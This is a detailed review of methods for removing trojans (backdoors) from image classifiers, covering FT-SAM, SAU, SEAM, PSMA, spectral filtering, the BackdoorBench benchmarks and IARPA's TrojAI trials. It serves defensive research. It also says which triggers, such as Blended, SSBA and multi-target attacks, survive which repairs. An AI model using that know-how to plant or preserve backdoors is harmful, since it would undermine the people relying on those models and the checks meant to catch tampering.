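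A trigger that has stopped working may start working again. The checkerboard's attack success rate fell to 45 per cent during the sequence, then returned to 100 per cent after the network learned the input-aware trigger. Some triggers also activated trojans planted with other triggers, which Li and colleagues suspect happens when the triggers have similar pixel patterns. A test with the original trigger can therefore make a repair look more permanent than it is.

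They then tested five repairs, each with 500 clean images. One of these, the Anti-Backdoor Model, uses interference between triggers. The table gives the ASR averaged over the ten triggers.

| Repair | One shared target | All-to-all | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% |
| Fine-Pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% |
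| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.67% | 49.30% | 68.05% |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, was the best repair for models with one target but among the worst for models with several. Its fidelity was about 0.82 with one target, 0.17 with all-to-all targets and 0.10 with random targets. Clean accuracy fell from about 93–94 per cent to 85–87 per cent in all three cases. With random targets, pruning raised the attack success rate of one trigger, an adversarial noise pattern, from 39.41 to 83.55 per cent.

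All three columns involve the same ten triggers, so the number of triggers cannot explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept one trigger and increased the number of targets. Together, the two studies suggest that several targets hinder current repairs more than several triggers do.

In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues got better results by using an unlearning step to expose the trojan and then applying a second repair, such as fine-tuning or Adversarial Neuron Pruning. These combinations reduced the ASR to 3 per cent or less and kept clean accuracy above 90 per cent.

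### Filtering out 18 directions

*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest attack success rates yet for a model with many triggers. The method filters the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. Like the method of Ahlers and colleagues, it relies on triggers shifting that activity in consistent directions, but it allows for more than one direction.

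The defender first records the average activity of the last convolutional layer on clean images, then subtracts this average from the activity on triggered images. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the differences are largest. To estimate how many directions matter, Chatterjee and colleagues calculate

k ≈ (Σᵢ λᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the strength of the differences along direction *i*. If the differences were spread evenly over five directions, *k* would be 5. Here they chose 18. For each new image, the filter changes the activity *h* to

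h′ = h − γ · V Vᵀ h

The columns of *V* are the 18 directions, and γ is 0.78. The filter therefore shrinks the activity along each direction by 78 per cent, so a value of 10 becomes 2.2.

In a test with four triggers, filtering one direction left an ASR of 50.25 per cent, filtering ten left 1.92 per cent and filtering 18 left 1.15 per cent. Filtering more than 18 did not lower the ASR further, but clean accuracy fell from 94.04 per cent with 18 directions to 57.00 per cent with 100.

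Chatterjee and colleagues used the same filter settings for six network designs, with two to eight triggers in each model. The attack success rate fell from 94.2–99.8 per cent to an average of 2.07 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.24 percentage points. The filter took less than a tenth of a millisecond per image. They did not report recovery accuracy.

These results depend on the defender having images that carry the attacker's triggers. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a "near-oracle" assumption, and a company with only a downloaded model could not meet it. Li and colleagues' combined methods also worked well when Chatterjee and colleagues gave them the triggered images. Their ASR on one network design was 1.90 to 3.20 per cent, compared with 1.33 per cent for the filter. Much of the filter's success may therefore come from knowing the triggers.

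To test the filter on unfamiliar triggers, the researchers built it from four of their eight trigger types and tried it on the other four. The ASR was 2.14 per cent, compared with 0.85 per cent for the familiar types. This is encouraging, but two of the eight types differ during training and use the same 3 by 3 patch on the finished model. If the split separated those two, one of the unfamiliar triggers was already familiar. The defender still needs triggered images from the same attack to build the filter.

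The figures are also hard to apply elsewhere because all the tests used CIFAR-10 and many of the training images were poisoned. Each trigger had its own share of the poisoned data, so eight triggers at 10 per cent each meant that 80 per cent of the training images were poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage. The clean accuracies are puzzling too, because with four triggers at 5 per cent each, the same filtered network design scored 94.04 per cent on validation images but 98.37 per cent on test images. An attacker who knew about the filter might also spread the trojan over more than 18 directions, which Chatterjee and colleagues leave to future work.

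Most importantly, every trigger in these experiments led to the same target class. The triggers therefore shared an effect that the filter could remove, which probably helps explain why it also worked on unfamiliar ones. An all-to-all trojan would push the activity towards ten different classes, along directions that the network may also need to recognise clean images. Filtering out all of those directions could do the kind of damage seen with 100 directions. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that a defender who already has samples can suppress many triggers at once, but they did not test the multi-target attacks that defeated the repairs in Li and colleagues' study.

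## Benchmark studies that test each defence against many attacks

Researchers usually test their own new defences, on attacks and settings they choose. A benchmark study runs many defences against the same attacks under the same conditions, which makes it easier to see where each one fails. Such studies depend on shared code for attacks and defences, which open-source platforms such as BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo provide. BackdoorBench also includes trojaned networks for testing and a public leaderboard.

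### Sixteen methods against eight attacks

In November 2024, Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench to compare 16 mitigation methods. They ran eight attacks at three poisoning rates on four network designs and three datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet), which gave 288 attack scenarios. Each method had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class to repair the network, and they repeated each repair with ten random samples of images. In total, they ran 122,236 experiments.

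These studies used default or published settings for every defence. This is realistic, because a defender who cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) can tune only for clean accuracy.

The two oldest methods, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning on clean images, served as baselines. No pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning's median results. Adversarial Neuron Pruning came close, but two later methods designed to improve on it did worse. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a fine-tuning method, did about as well as plain fine-tuning. I-BAU, another fine-tuning method, had left low ASRs against warps in the FeatureRE comparison, but here it did worse than plain fine-tuning on ASR, clean accuracy and recovery. Dunnett and colleagues concluded that progress since 2018 had been smaller than most papers claimed.

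Only two methods, FT-SAM and SAU, clearly improved on plain fine-tuning. Both had a lower median attack success rate, better recovery, and more consistent results across scenarios.

### How FT-SAM and SAU work

The inventors of FT-SAM noticed that plain fine-tuning barely changes the size of a network's weights. They also found that larger weights tend to belong to neurons that react more strongly to the trigger. They suspected that fine-tuning gets stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the error on clean images, while the trojan is still intact. FT-SAM tries to get out of it by solving

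minimise over θ [ maximise over ξ, with ‖T⁻¹ξ‖ ≤ ε: L(θ + ξ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, ξ is a temporary change to them, *L* is the error on clean images and ε limits the size of the change. Each training step has two parts:

1. Find the small change to the weights that increases the error most.
2. Work out how to reduce the error at that disturbed point, and apply this correction to the original weights.

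The term T⁻¹ divides the change in each weight by the size of that weight, so moving a weight of 2 by 0.2 uses as much of the limit as moving a weight of 1 by 0.1. Large weights, which are the most closely linked to the trojan, can therefore move further. Adversarial Neuron Pruning also disturbs the weights, but it uses the result to decide which neurons to delete, whereas FT-SAM retrains the whole network.

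SAU, short for shared adversarial unlearning, disturbs the images instead. The difficulty with this approach is that every network, trojaned or not, has adversarial examples, and training against those may leave the trojan alone. SAU tries to tell the two apart by comparing the original suspect network with the copy under repair. For each clean image *x*, it searches for a small change δ that makes the following as large as possible:

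(λ₁/2) · [L(x + δ; θ) + L(x + δ; θ₀)] − λ₂ · JS

The copy's weights are θ and the original's are θ₀. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how much the two networks' predictions differ. A high total means that both networks are wrong about the image in the same way, which is more typical of a trigger than of an ordinary adversarial example.

SAU then trains the copy on clean images and adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each disturbed image that it misclassifies, where *p* is the probability of the wrong label. The penalty is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1. It lowers the probability of the wrong label without directly raising that of the right one, which may be one reason why recovery remained poor. The SAU paper was nevertheless the only one surveyed that had measured recovery.

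SAU and FT-SAM both lower clean accuracy more than plain fine-tuning does. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss in *TARE* by running defences on CIFAR-10 networks without a working trojan. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points and SAU by 2.70. In a related test, FT-SAM lowered it by 1.09 points. FT-SAM also loses more accuracy as clean images become scarce, while SAU is steadier across network designs and amounts of data.

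FT-SAM did worst against the Blended attack and SSBA, and SAU did worst against SSBA and WaNet. SSBA generates a different, barely visible pattern for each image and spreads it across the whole picture. Choosing SAU over FT-SAM would therefore help against Blended, and choosing FT-SAM would help against WaNet, but neither choice would help against SSBA. Attacks also succeeded markedly more often against FT-SAM when the attacker poisoned less of the training data.

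Newer attacks can defeat FT-SAM more completely. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a trigger for attacks that leave every training label correct. After an FT-SAM repair with 5 per cent of the clean data, the ASR was still 94.81 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 83.51 per cent on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.54 per cent, which would have given a defender no sign that the repair had failed.

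### Triggers that were easier to remove than expected

Dunnett and colleagues found that most of the better methods removed input-dependent triggers more successfully than fixed ones, with lower median attack success rates and better recovery, even though input-dependent triggers are harder to reconstruct. The exception was SSBA, which, along with the much older Blended attack, was the hardest to remove overall.

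The BadNets patch was also harder to remove than expected for such an old attack. FT-SAM and SAU handled it consistently, but the results of most other methods varied widely. Matching the defence to the shape of the trigger did not help much. Methods that search for a change to a few pixels had no clear advantage against patches, and methods that search for a faint change to many pixels often failed against the Blended and SSBA attacks.

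Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10. They counted a trojan as removed if the ASR fell to 5 per cent or less. The three methods removed BadNets in all 33 runs and WaNet in 21 of 24, but removed Blended and three other whole-image triggers in 1 of 69.

The same researchers discovered a flaw in BackdoorBench that could have made the input-dependent attacks look easier to defend against than they are. Training normally ends with a period of smaller adjustments to the weights, which improves accuracy. For WaNet and two other input-dependent attacks, BPP and Input-Aware, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in adjustment size for the 100th pass through the data, which is when training stops, so the resulting networks are under-trained. Fine-tuning them on clean images completes the training, so a repair can appear to improve accuracy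 when the same fine-tuning would also have improved a network without a trojan.

Dunnett and colleagues used the platform's default attack settings, so the accuracy losses they report for these three attacks are probably too low. However, the flaw does not seem to explain why WaNet was easy to remove. When Xu and colleagues corrected WaNet's training schedule, the three methods removed the trojan in all 33 runs. When they gave BadNets the faulty schedule, the number of successful removals fell from 33 to 15. If anything, under-training made trojans harder to remove. The evidence suggests that ordinary retraining can overwrite a trojan even when its trigger is very hard to reconstruct.

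### What 183 papers left untested

In a November 2025 paper, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers to assess how reliable the published evidence for defences was. Almost all of them came from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual test used a small-image dataset and a ResNet, one family of network designs.

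The attacks were also old. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common, and the newest of the five most popular dated from 2021. Attacks that keep the correct labels were rare. About 58 per cent of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the trojan to evade it.

Some papers did not report enough to show whether a repair was useful. At AI conferences, about 65 per cent of papers gave the attack success rate (ASR), but only 48 per cent gave clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80 per cent gave the ASR and 39 per cent gave clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, readers cannot tell whether a repair lowered the ASR only by badly damaging the network's normal performance.

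Most papers also did not discuss what the defence does to a network that has no trojan. This matters because a defender seldom knows whether a trojan is present. Xu and colleagues express the expected loss of accuracy as

(1 − p) · cost on a clean network + p · cost on a trojaned network

where *p* is the probability that the network has a trojan. In their BadNets tests, SAU cost 2.70 points on clean networks and 1.39 on trojaned ones. If one network in a hundred has a trojan, the expected cost is 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39, or about 2.69 points. The figure that benchmarks normally publish is 1.39, roughly half of that.

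Newer papers have improved on some of these habits. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence against ten attacks, including four that leave the training labels correct. Its main results still come from CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, and the ImageNet-1K results are in an appendix.

### From small pictures to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, of which 2,798 finished successfully. They tested 15 defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, again with default settings. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that splits a picture into tiles and learns how the tiles relate.

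The five attacks tested were the familiar BadNets, Blended and WaNet, plus AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is an adversarial pattern that works on many images. Narcissus keeps every label correct, so the attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class. In CIFAR-100 that limits the poison to 1 per cent of the training set, yet Narcissus still worked on 84 per cent of triggered images in an undefended ResNet-18.

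On the digits, the choice of trigger made little difference. NAD and PDB gave the best results. In PDB, the defender controls the training and plants a second trojan, then adds its trigger to every input so that the defensive trojan overrides the attacker's. PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99 per cent, with an average ASR below 10 per cent.

On CIFAR-100, the results depended far more on the trigger. PDB and NAD still reduced the ASR for patches and added patterns to 1 per cent or less, with clean accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent. Narcissus was much harder to stop. The methods that reduced its ASR the most did so by cutting clean accuracy to below 10 per cent. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the trojan to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part. It left an ASR of about 22 per cent and clean accuracy of about 53 per cent.

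A defence that works against difficult triggers can still fail against simple ones. The simple BadNets attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8 per cent against one method that sorts the training data into compatible groups. Results also varied widely with the network design. With Trap and Replace, the ASR averaged over the attacks was about 7 per cent on one convolutional network and about 51 per cent on the vision transformer.

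Some of the attacks were weak, which makes certain defences look better than they are. Without any defence, Blended worked on only 37 to 51 per cent of triggered CIFAR-100 images in the three convolutional networks, and WaNet on 34 to 48 per cent. A repair that leaves an attack success rate of 25 per cent here has removed perhaps half of the attack. When Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

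Most defences performed far worse on ImageNet-1K. The table shows averages over the network designs and attacks, with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers ran the defence without an attack. Undefended networks scored between 58 and 82 per cent in that case.

| Defence | When it acts | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, no attack |
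|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 0.5% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 11.0% | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | During training | 33.3% | 0.1% | 69.7% |
| BadExpert | On each input | 69.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Scale-Up | On each input | 87.1% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| I-BAU | On the finished network | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| NAD | On the finished network | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

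With 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.1 per cent is no better than guessing. NAD's attack success rate of 50 per cent probably comes from averaging results from networks that always gave the attacker's label and networks that never did. I-BAU's low attack success rate is not reassuring either, because a network that is wrong 98 per cent of the time is useless even without a trigger. PDB, which performed very well on the smaller datasets, did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

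The two methods for repairing trained networks destroyed accuracy even when there was no trojan, so unsuitable settings may be as much to blame as the methods themselves. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably understated how well several defences can work. But a company that downloaded the published code would start from the same settings. It could adjust them to raise accuracy on clean inputs, but it still wouldn't know whether the trojan had survived.

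Metasift was the only defence that combined a low ASR with good accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and it did so on all four network designs. It selects training images that are likely to be clean, so that the defender can train on those. This is useful to a company that collects its own data from the web. Someone who receives a finished model usually has no training data to sort. Even with the data, they would have to train a new network, because sorting would not change one that has already learned the trojan. Metasift also did poorly on CIFAR-100, where it left clean accuracy of only 9 to 13 per cent.

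### Why the average misleads

Benchmark studies often combine the results for many attacks into an average or a median. This can hide the result that matters most to a defender. Suppose two defences leave the following ASRs against four attacks:

| Defence | Patch | Stripes | Warp | Blend | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 23% | 90% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 28% | 30% |

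Defence A has the lower average attack success rate, and its median is only 1 per cent. However, an attacker who uses the blend attack will still succeed nine times out of ten. Defence B is mediocre against every attack, but none succeeds against it more than 30 per cent of the time.

A defence's average result across attacks can understate the risk, because attackers don't have to pick triggers at random. They can read the benchmarks and look up which triggers survive a particular defence. Even an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can choose Blended or SSBA, the two triggers that Dunnett and colleagues' methods were least effective against.

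The worst case should include only attacks that the attacker can carry out. In Dunnett and colleagues' classification, WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack require control of the training, so a defender who trains in-house can leave them out. That defender still has to include Blended and SSBA, which require only poisoned data.

Real benchmark results vary as much as the invented ones. BackdoorBench's combined score, the defence effectiveness rating, is

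½ · [fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1]

with a rise in either counted as zero. A perfect repair scores close to 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that Anti-Backdoor Learning scored between 0.12 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. A score of 0.12 is possible only if clean accuracy fell by at least 76 percentage points. No single average would tell a defender to expect both an almost perfect repair and a ruined network.

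Some researchers already judge defences by their worst results. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares repairs for networks that locate objects in images, under two possible attacker aims. Because the defender does not know which aim to expect, the paper recommends the variant that is most reliable under both.

Averaging over classes can similarly hide losses in clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after a repair. If one class out of 100 loses 50 points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and gains in other classes can offset even that drop.

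Some repairs that looked successful greatly reduced accuracy on individual classes. Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut the attack success rate of a BadNets trojan on CIFAR-100 to 5.73 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. On German traffic signs, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points after an input-aware attack, but accuracy on the worst-affected sign fell by about 25 points. For a car, failing to recognise one kind of sign could be as dangerous as the original trojan.

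Defenders also cannot easily predict which class a repair will harm most. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the attack's target class was never the one harmed most, and different repairs usually harmed different classes. A defender with enough clean images can check each class separately, but this check would reveal almost nothing with two images per class, the fewest Dunnett and colleagues used.

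### No test with several targets

Neither Dunnett and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues tested an attack with more than one target class. Dunnett and colleagues mention attacks on all classes, but they define the attack success rate for a single target label. The rankings in these two studies may therefore not apply to all-to-all trojans. Adversarial Neuron Pruning was one of their better pruning methods, but did badly in Li and colleagues' experiment once the ten triggers no longer shared a target.

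Most work from 2026 has the same limitation. Song and colleagues tested only single-target attacks, and the decoy-shortcut defence was tested with one target label per dataset. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) introduces BVBench, the closest thing to a multi-target benchmark, but for a different setting. In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people or objects and train a model together without pooling their data. BVBench's instructions specify tests with several attackers, whose targets may be the same or may conflict.

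Results from that setting are weak evidence of how a repair would perform on a downloaded image classifier. Adding an all-to-all test to an image benchmark would be fairly simple, though, because only the labels on the poisoned images have to change.

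## The TrojAI programme's mitigation trials

The benchmark studies used public attacks and code, so a researcher can tune a new defence to them. The TrojAI programme made such tuning harder by testing defences on models that the defences' developers had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

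IARPA at first wanted only software that would detect a trojan before anyone used the model. Its *Intelligence Value* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A trojan could make it label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme and added mitigation, but this remained a small part of the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 rounds. Only two tested mitigation, one on image classifiers in June 2024 and one on language models that October.

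### Sealed software and hidden models

Each team packed its software into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. NIST ran the container on a machine with no internet connection, against models it had kept secret, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams were not given the test models because people might have inspected them and solved the problem by hand, and the programme wanted tools that work automatically.

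Hiding the models did not fully prevent teams from tuning their methods to them, because a team could submit about every 12 hours, keep the changes that raised its score and drop the rest. In most detection rounds, NIST had a further "holdout" set of models to check for this, but the image mitigation round had none.

For that round, NIST trained clean and trojaned models and kept clean and triggered test images for each. The teams' software received the models with no indication of which had trojans, repaired them and returned them for scoring. One track, called free-form, let teams process the inputs or the network's internal activity while the model ran. The other, called weights-only, was closer to ordinary deployment because it produced a corrected model with nothing extra to run.

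The main score was fidelity. Clean models have no attack to weaken, so the programme set fidelity's attack success rate (ASR) factor to 1 for them and scored only the share of accuracy they kept. Any repair that reduced a clean model's accuracy therefore lost points, a penalty most published tests do not impose.

### PSMA: learning from known trojans

Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), from the research institute SRI International, has the highest image scores in the final report. PSMA is a separate neural network that compares the suspect model's internal activity on each incoming image with its activity on a set of reference images. One version then accepts or rejects the image. The other changes the activity so that the model should give the right label.

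SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers from a TrojAI round held in September 2022. Half had trojans with one or more patch triggers. PSMA used up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures per model, and 300 clean pictures as references.

What is learned from one model is hard to apply to another because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons arranged differently, so the fifth neuron in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. SRI designed PSMA to work regardless of neuron order. Shuffling the suspect model's neurons doesn't change the decision to reject, and the corrected activity is shuffled in the same way.

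Reese and colleagues compare both versions with simple weight pruning on the June 2024 round:

| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the same report gives activation correction a fidelity of 0.94, and the table's other columns support that figure. If half the models were clean and the ASR and clean accuracy both started close to 1, activation correction would score 0.93 × 0.96, or about 0.89, on the trojaned models and 0.98 on the clean ones, an average of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for rejection, matching the table, so the table's 0.97 for activation correction is probably a slip.

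PSMA needs few reference images. In tests on models from the 2022 round, the rejecting version made the right decision 81 per cent of the time with one reference image, 87 per cent with ten and 90 per cent with 300.

The quality of the reference images matters more. With 300 suitable images, activation correction left an ASR of 17.8 per cent on the 2022 models, more than twice the 7 per cent in the June 2024 round. With images from a different domain, the ASR rose to 29.0 per cent and clean accuracy fell from about 97 to 90 or 91 per cent. By the calculation above, fidelity would drop from about 0.88 to 0.78.

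Five poisoned images among the 300 raised the ASR to 25.7 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a defender would have had no warning. SRI brought the ASR down to 19.8 per cent by including poisoned references in PSMA's training. Reese and colleagues say that PSMA holds the ASR to between 20 and 25 per cent with bad references, but their own figure for unsuitable images is higher.

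Other teams cleaned or screened the inputs. The Boston University team blurred each picture, or removed its finest detail with a Fourier transform, on the theory that triggers consist of sharp, fine patterns. That is plausible for a small patch but much less so for a smooth warp or a colour filter. The team also ran the model five times with random neurons switched off. The model's confidence should fall on clean inputs but stay steady on triggered ones.

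### SEAM: forget, then relearn

PSMA has to keep running alongside the model. Other teams changed the model itself, and their papers give more detail about which attacks they tested than the programme's report does.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, set out to change the model more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their method, SEAM, first makes the model fail:

1. Give a few clean images random wrong labels and train the model on them, with new wrong labels on each pass. Stop when its accuracy on these images falls below a threshold, which is 20 per cent for a ten-class model.
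2. Train the model on clean images with their correct labels until its accuracy returns.

The first step mostly changes the layers near the output. The earlier layers keep much of what they learned about edges, shapes and textures, so the network relearns quickly. In one test on CIFAR-10, a single pass over 1,000 mislabelled images brought both clean accuracy and attack success rate close to zero.

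The trojan should not return in the second step because the relearning images do not contain the trigger. Zhu and colleagues support this with a simplified mathematical model of the network. In that model, the effect of relearning on any set of images *X* depends on

‖V_Xᵀ V_C‖²

where V_X and V_C describe how the network represents the images in *X* and the clean images used for relearning. The value is large when the two sets look alike to the network. New clean photographs overlap heavily with the relearning images, so their correct labels come back. Triggered images should overlap less, so relearning should affect them less.

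If relearning hardly affects triggered images, as this explanation suggests, they may keep the scrambled labels from the first step. The network would no longer classify a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it might not classify it as "stop" either. Zhu and colleagues measured the ASR and clean accuracy but not recovery accuracy. An attacker could also train the network to represent triggered and clean images alike, as in the adaptive attack on FeatureRE, which should weaken the separation SEAM relies on.

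SEAM did well when clean data was scarce. The researchers ran it on image classifiers from two early TrojAI rounds, which contained 3,198 models, with only three to five clean images per class. They define fidelity differently, as clean accuracy after the repair minus the remaining ASR, divided by clean accuracy before the repair. SEAM averaged 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for Fine-Pruning and 0.53 to 0.54 for Neural Cleanse. It took 39 seconds per model, compared with 34 to 87 minutes for the other two.

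More data narrowed or reversed SEAM's lead. With a tenth of the training set available, Fine-Pruning beat SEAM on all four German traffic-sign networks whose trigger was a fake reflection.

### ETF-FT: a symmetric last layer

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, repair a model by replacing its last layer. That layer holds one list of weights, or vector, for each class. When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, these vectors tend towards a symmetric arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. They all have the same length, and the angle between any two satisfies

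cos(angle) = −1 ÷ (K − 1)

where *K* is the number of classes. With three classes, the vectors point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoke wheel.

A trojan breaks this symmetry because the network has to assign triggered images of every kind to one class. In the researchers' tests, the target class had a shorter vector than the others. On CIFAR-100, the spread of the vector lengths relative to their average was 0.009 for a clean network, 0.017 with 1 per cent of the data poisoned and 0.053 with 5 per cent.

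The repair, ETF-FT, overwrites the last layer with a randomly chosen ETF, freezes it and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. The method also worked when the clean images amounted to only 1 per cent of the training set and had random areas erased. In that test, ETF-FT left an ASR of 3.37 per cent and clean accuracy of 87.99 per cent, compared with clean accuracy of 81.66 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

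It is less clear that symmetry explains the success. To test the defence against an adaptive attacker, Gu and colleagues trained a trojan into a network whose last layer was already a fixed ETF. The trojan still had an ASR of 90.65 per cent, so a symmetric last layer does not prevent trojans. ETF-FT nevertheless cut the ASR to 2.56 per cent. Perhaps the main benefit comes from replacing the last layer, which forces the earlier layers to change far more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

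### MergeGuard: fewer layers

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, force large changes by removing layers. Between two layers, a network normally applies an activation function that treats negative values differently from positive ones. MergeGuard uses

f(x) = max(0, x) + α · min(0, x)

When α is 0, a value of −4 becomes 0. When α is 1, it stays at −4, and the function no longer does anything. Two layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one:

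W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The defender fine-tunes the model on clean images with a penalty of (1 − α)², which pushes α towards 1, and then merges the layers. The researchers applied this method near the output, where they assumed the trojan would be. It also made a vision transformer 15 per cent smaller, but merging convolutional layers can make a network larger, because two 3 by 3 filters combine into one 5 by 5 filter.

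The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each method. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time. SEAM had 10 per cent of the training data for relearning, and the other two methods had 5 per cent for the whole repair. A dash means that these comparisons gave no result for that combination of attack and method.

| Attack | SEAM, ResNet | ETF-FT, ResNet | ETF-FT, transformer | MergeGuard, ResNet | MergeGuard, transformer |
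|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | – | 2.85% | 1.15% | 11.37% | 11.38% |
| TrojanNN (trigger designed to excite chosen neurons) | – | 0.04% | 10.76% | 3.88% | 7.39% |
| TrojanNet (small trigger-spotting network merged into the model) | 3.17% | – | – | – | – |
| Fake reflection | 2.10% | – | – | – | – |
| Colour filter | – | 2.28% and 14.9% | – | – | – |
| Blended | – | – | – | 3.73% | 3.67% |
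| Warp (WaNet) | – | – | – | 1.53% | 1.62% |
| Faint stripes | – | – | – | 0.14% | 1.99% |

The two colour-filter results for ETF-FT come from different filters. The higher result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by about 8 points with both filters. FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that did well in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, left a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy than ETF-FT on both.

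MergeGuard has the widest coverage but did worst on the BadNets patch, the oldest and simplest attack. It did much better than FT-SAM on the transformer, with an average attack success rate of 5.21 per cent compared with 81.92 per cent. FT-SAM did slightly better on the ResNet, with 3.39 per cent compared with MergeGuard's 4.13 per cent.

That large gap on the transformer is somewhat suspect. Both papers tested FT-SAM on a BadNets patch with the same dataset, poisoning rate, amount of clean data and type of transformer. Gu and colleagues report an ASR of 1.93 per cent after the repair, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report 89.07 per cent. *MergeGuard* also gives the same pair of figures for plain fine-tuning against the patch as for FT-SAM against the warp, which may be a copying error.

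The tuning also favoured the mitigation methods. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, and for each method kept the one that most reduced the attack success rate. A defender without triggered images cannot choose a learning rate this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires them.

### How far the scores carry

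TrojAI's sealed test avoided that problem, but it was small. For the June 2024 round, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes a public training set of 288 models with a few network designs. The hidden test set had only 24 models, according to Reese and colleagues, so one completely failed repair would lower an otherwise excellent average by about 0.04.

PSMA's training material also resembled its test material. Its training models came from the 2022 round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which used synthetic images built on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. SRI used only patch trojans. A hospital that wanted to protect an X-ray classifier with PSMA would probably have to train many trojaned X-ray models first, and the published scores do not show whether PSMA would detect blended or warping triggers.

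The programme's detection results are more direct evidence of over-specialisation, because the teams entered detectors in many more rounds. Reese and colleagues report AUROC scores for detectors that search for a trigger. Purdue University's detectors scored at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds listed for the university. Indiana University's detectors scored 0.95 on models that judge the sentiment of a text in March 2021, but 0.79 on the same task a month later and 0.61 on an image round in February 2021. SRI's detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on two rounds of game-playing agents and 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

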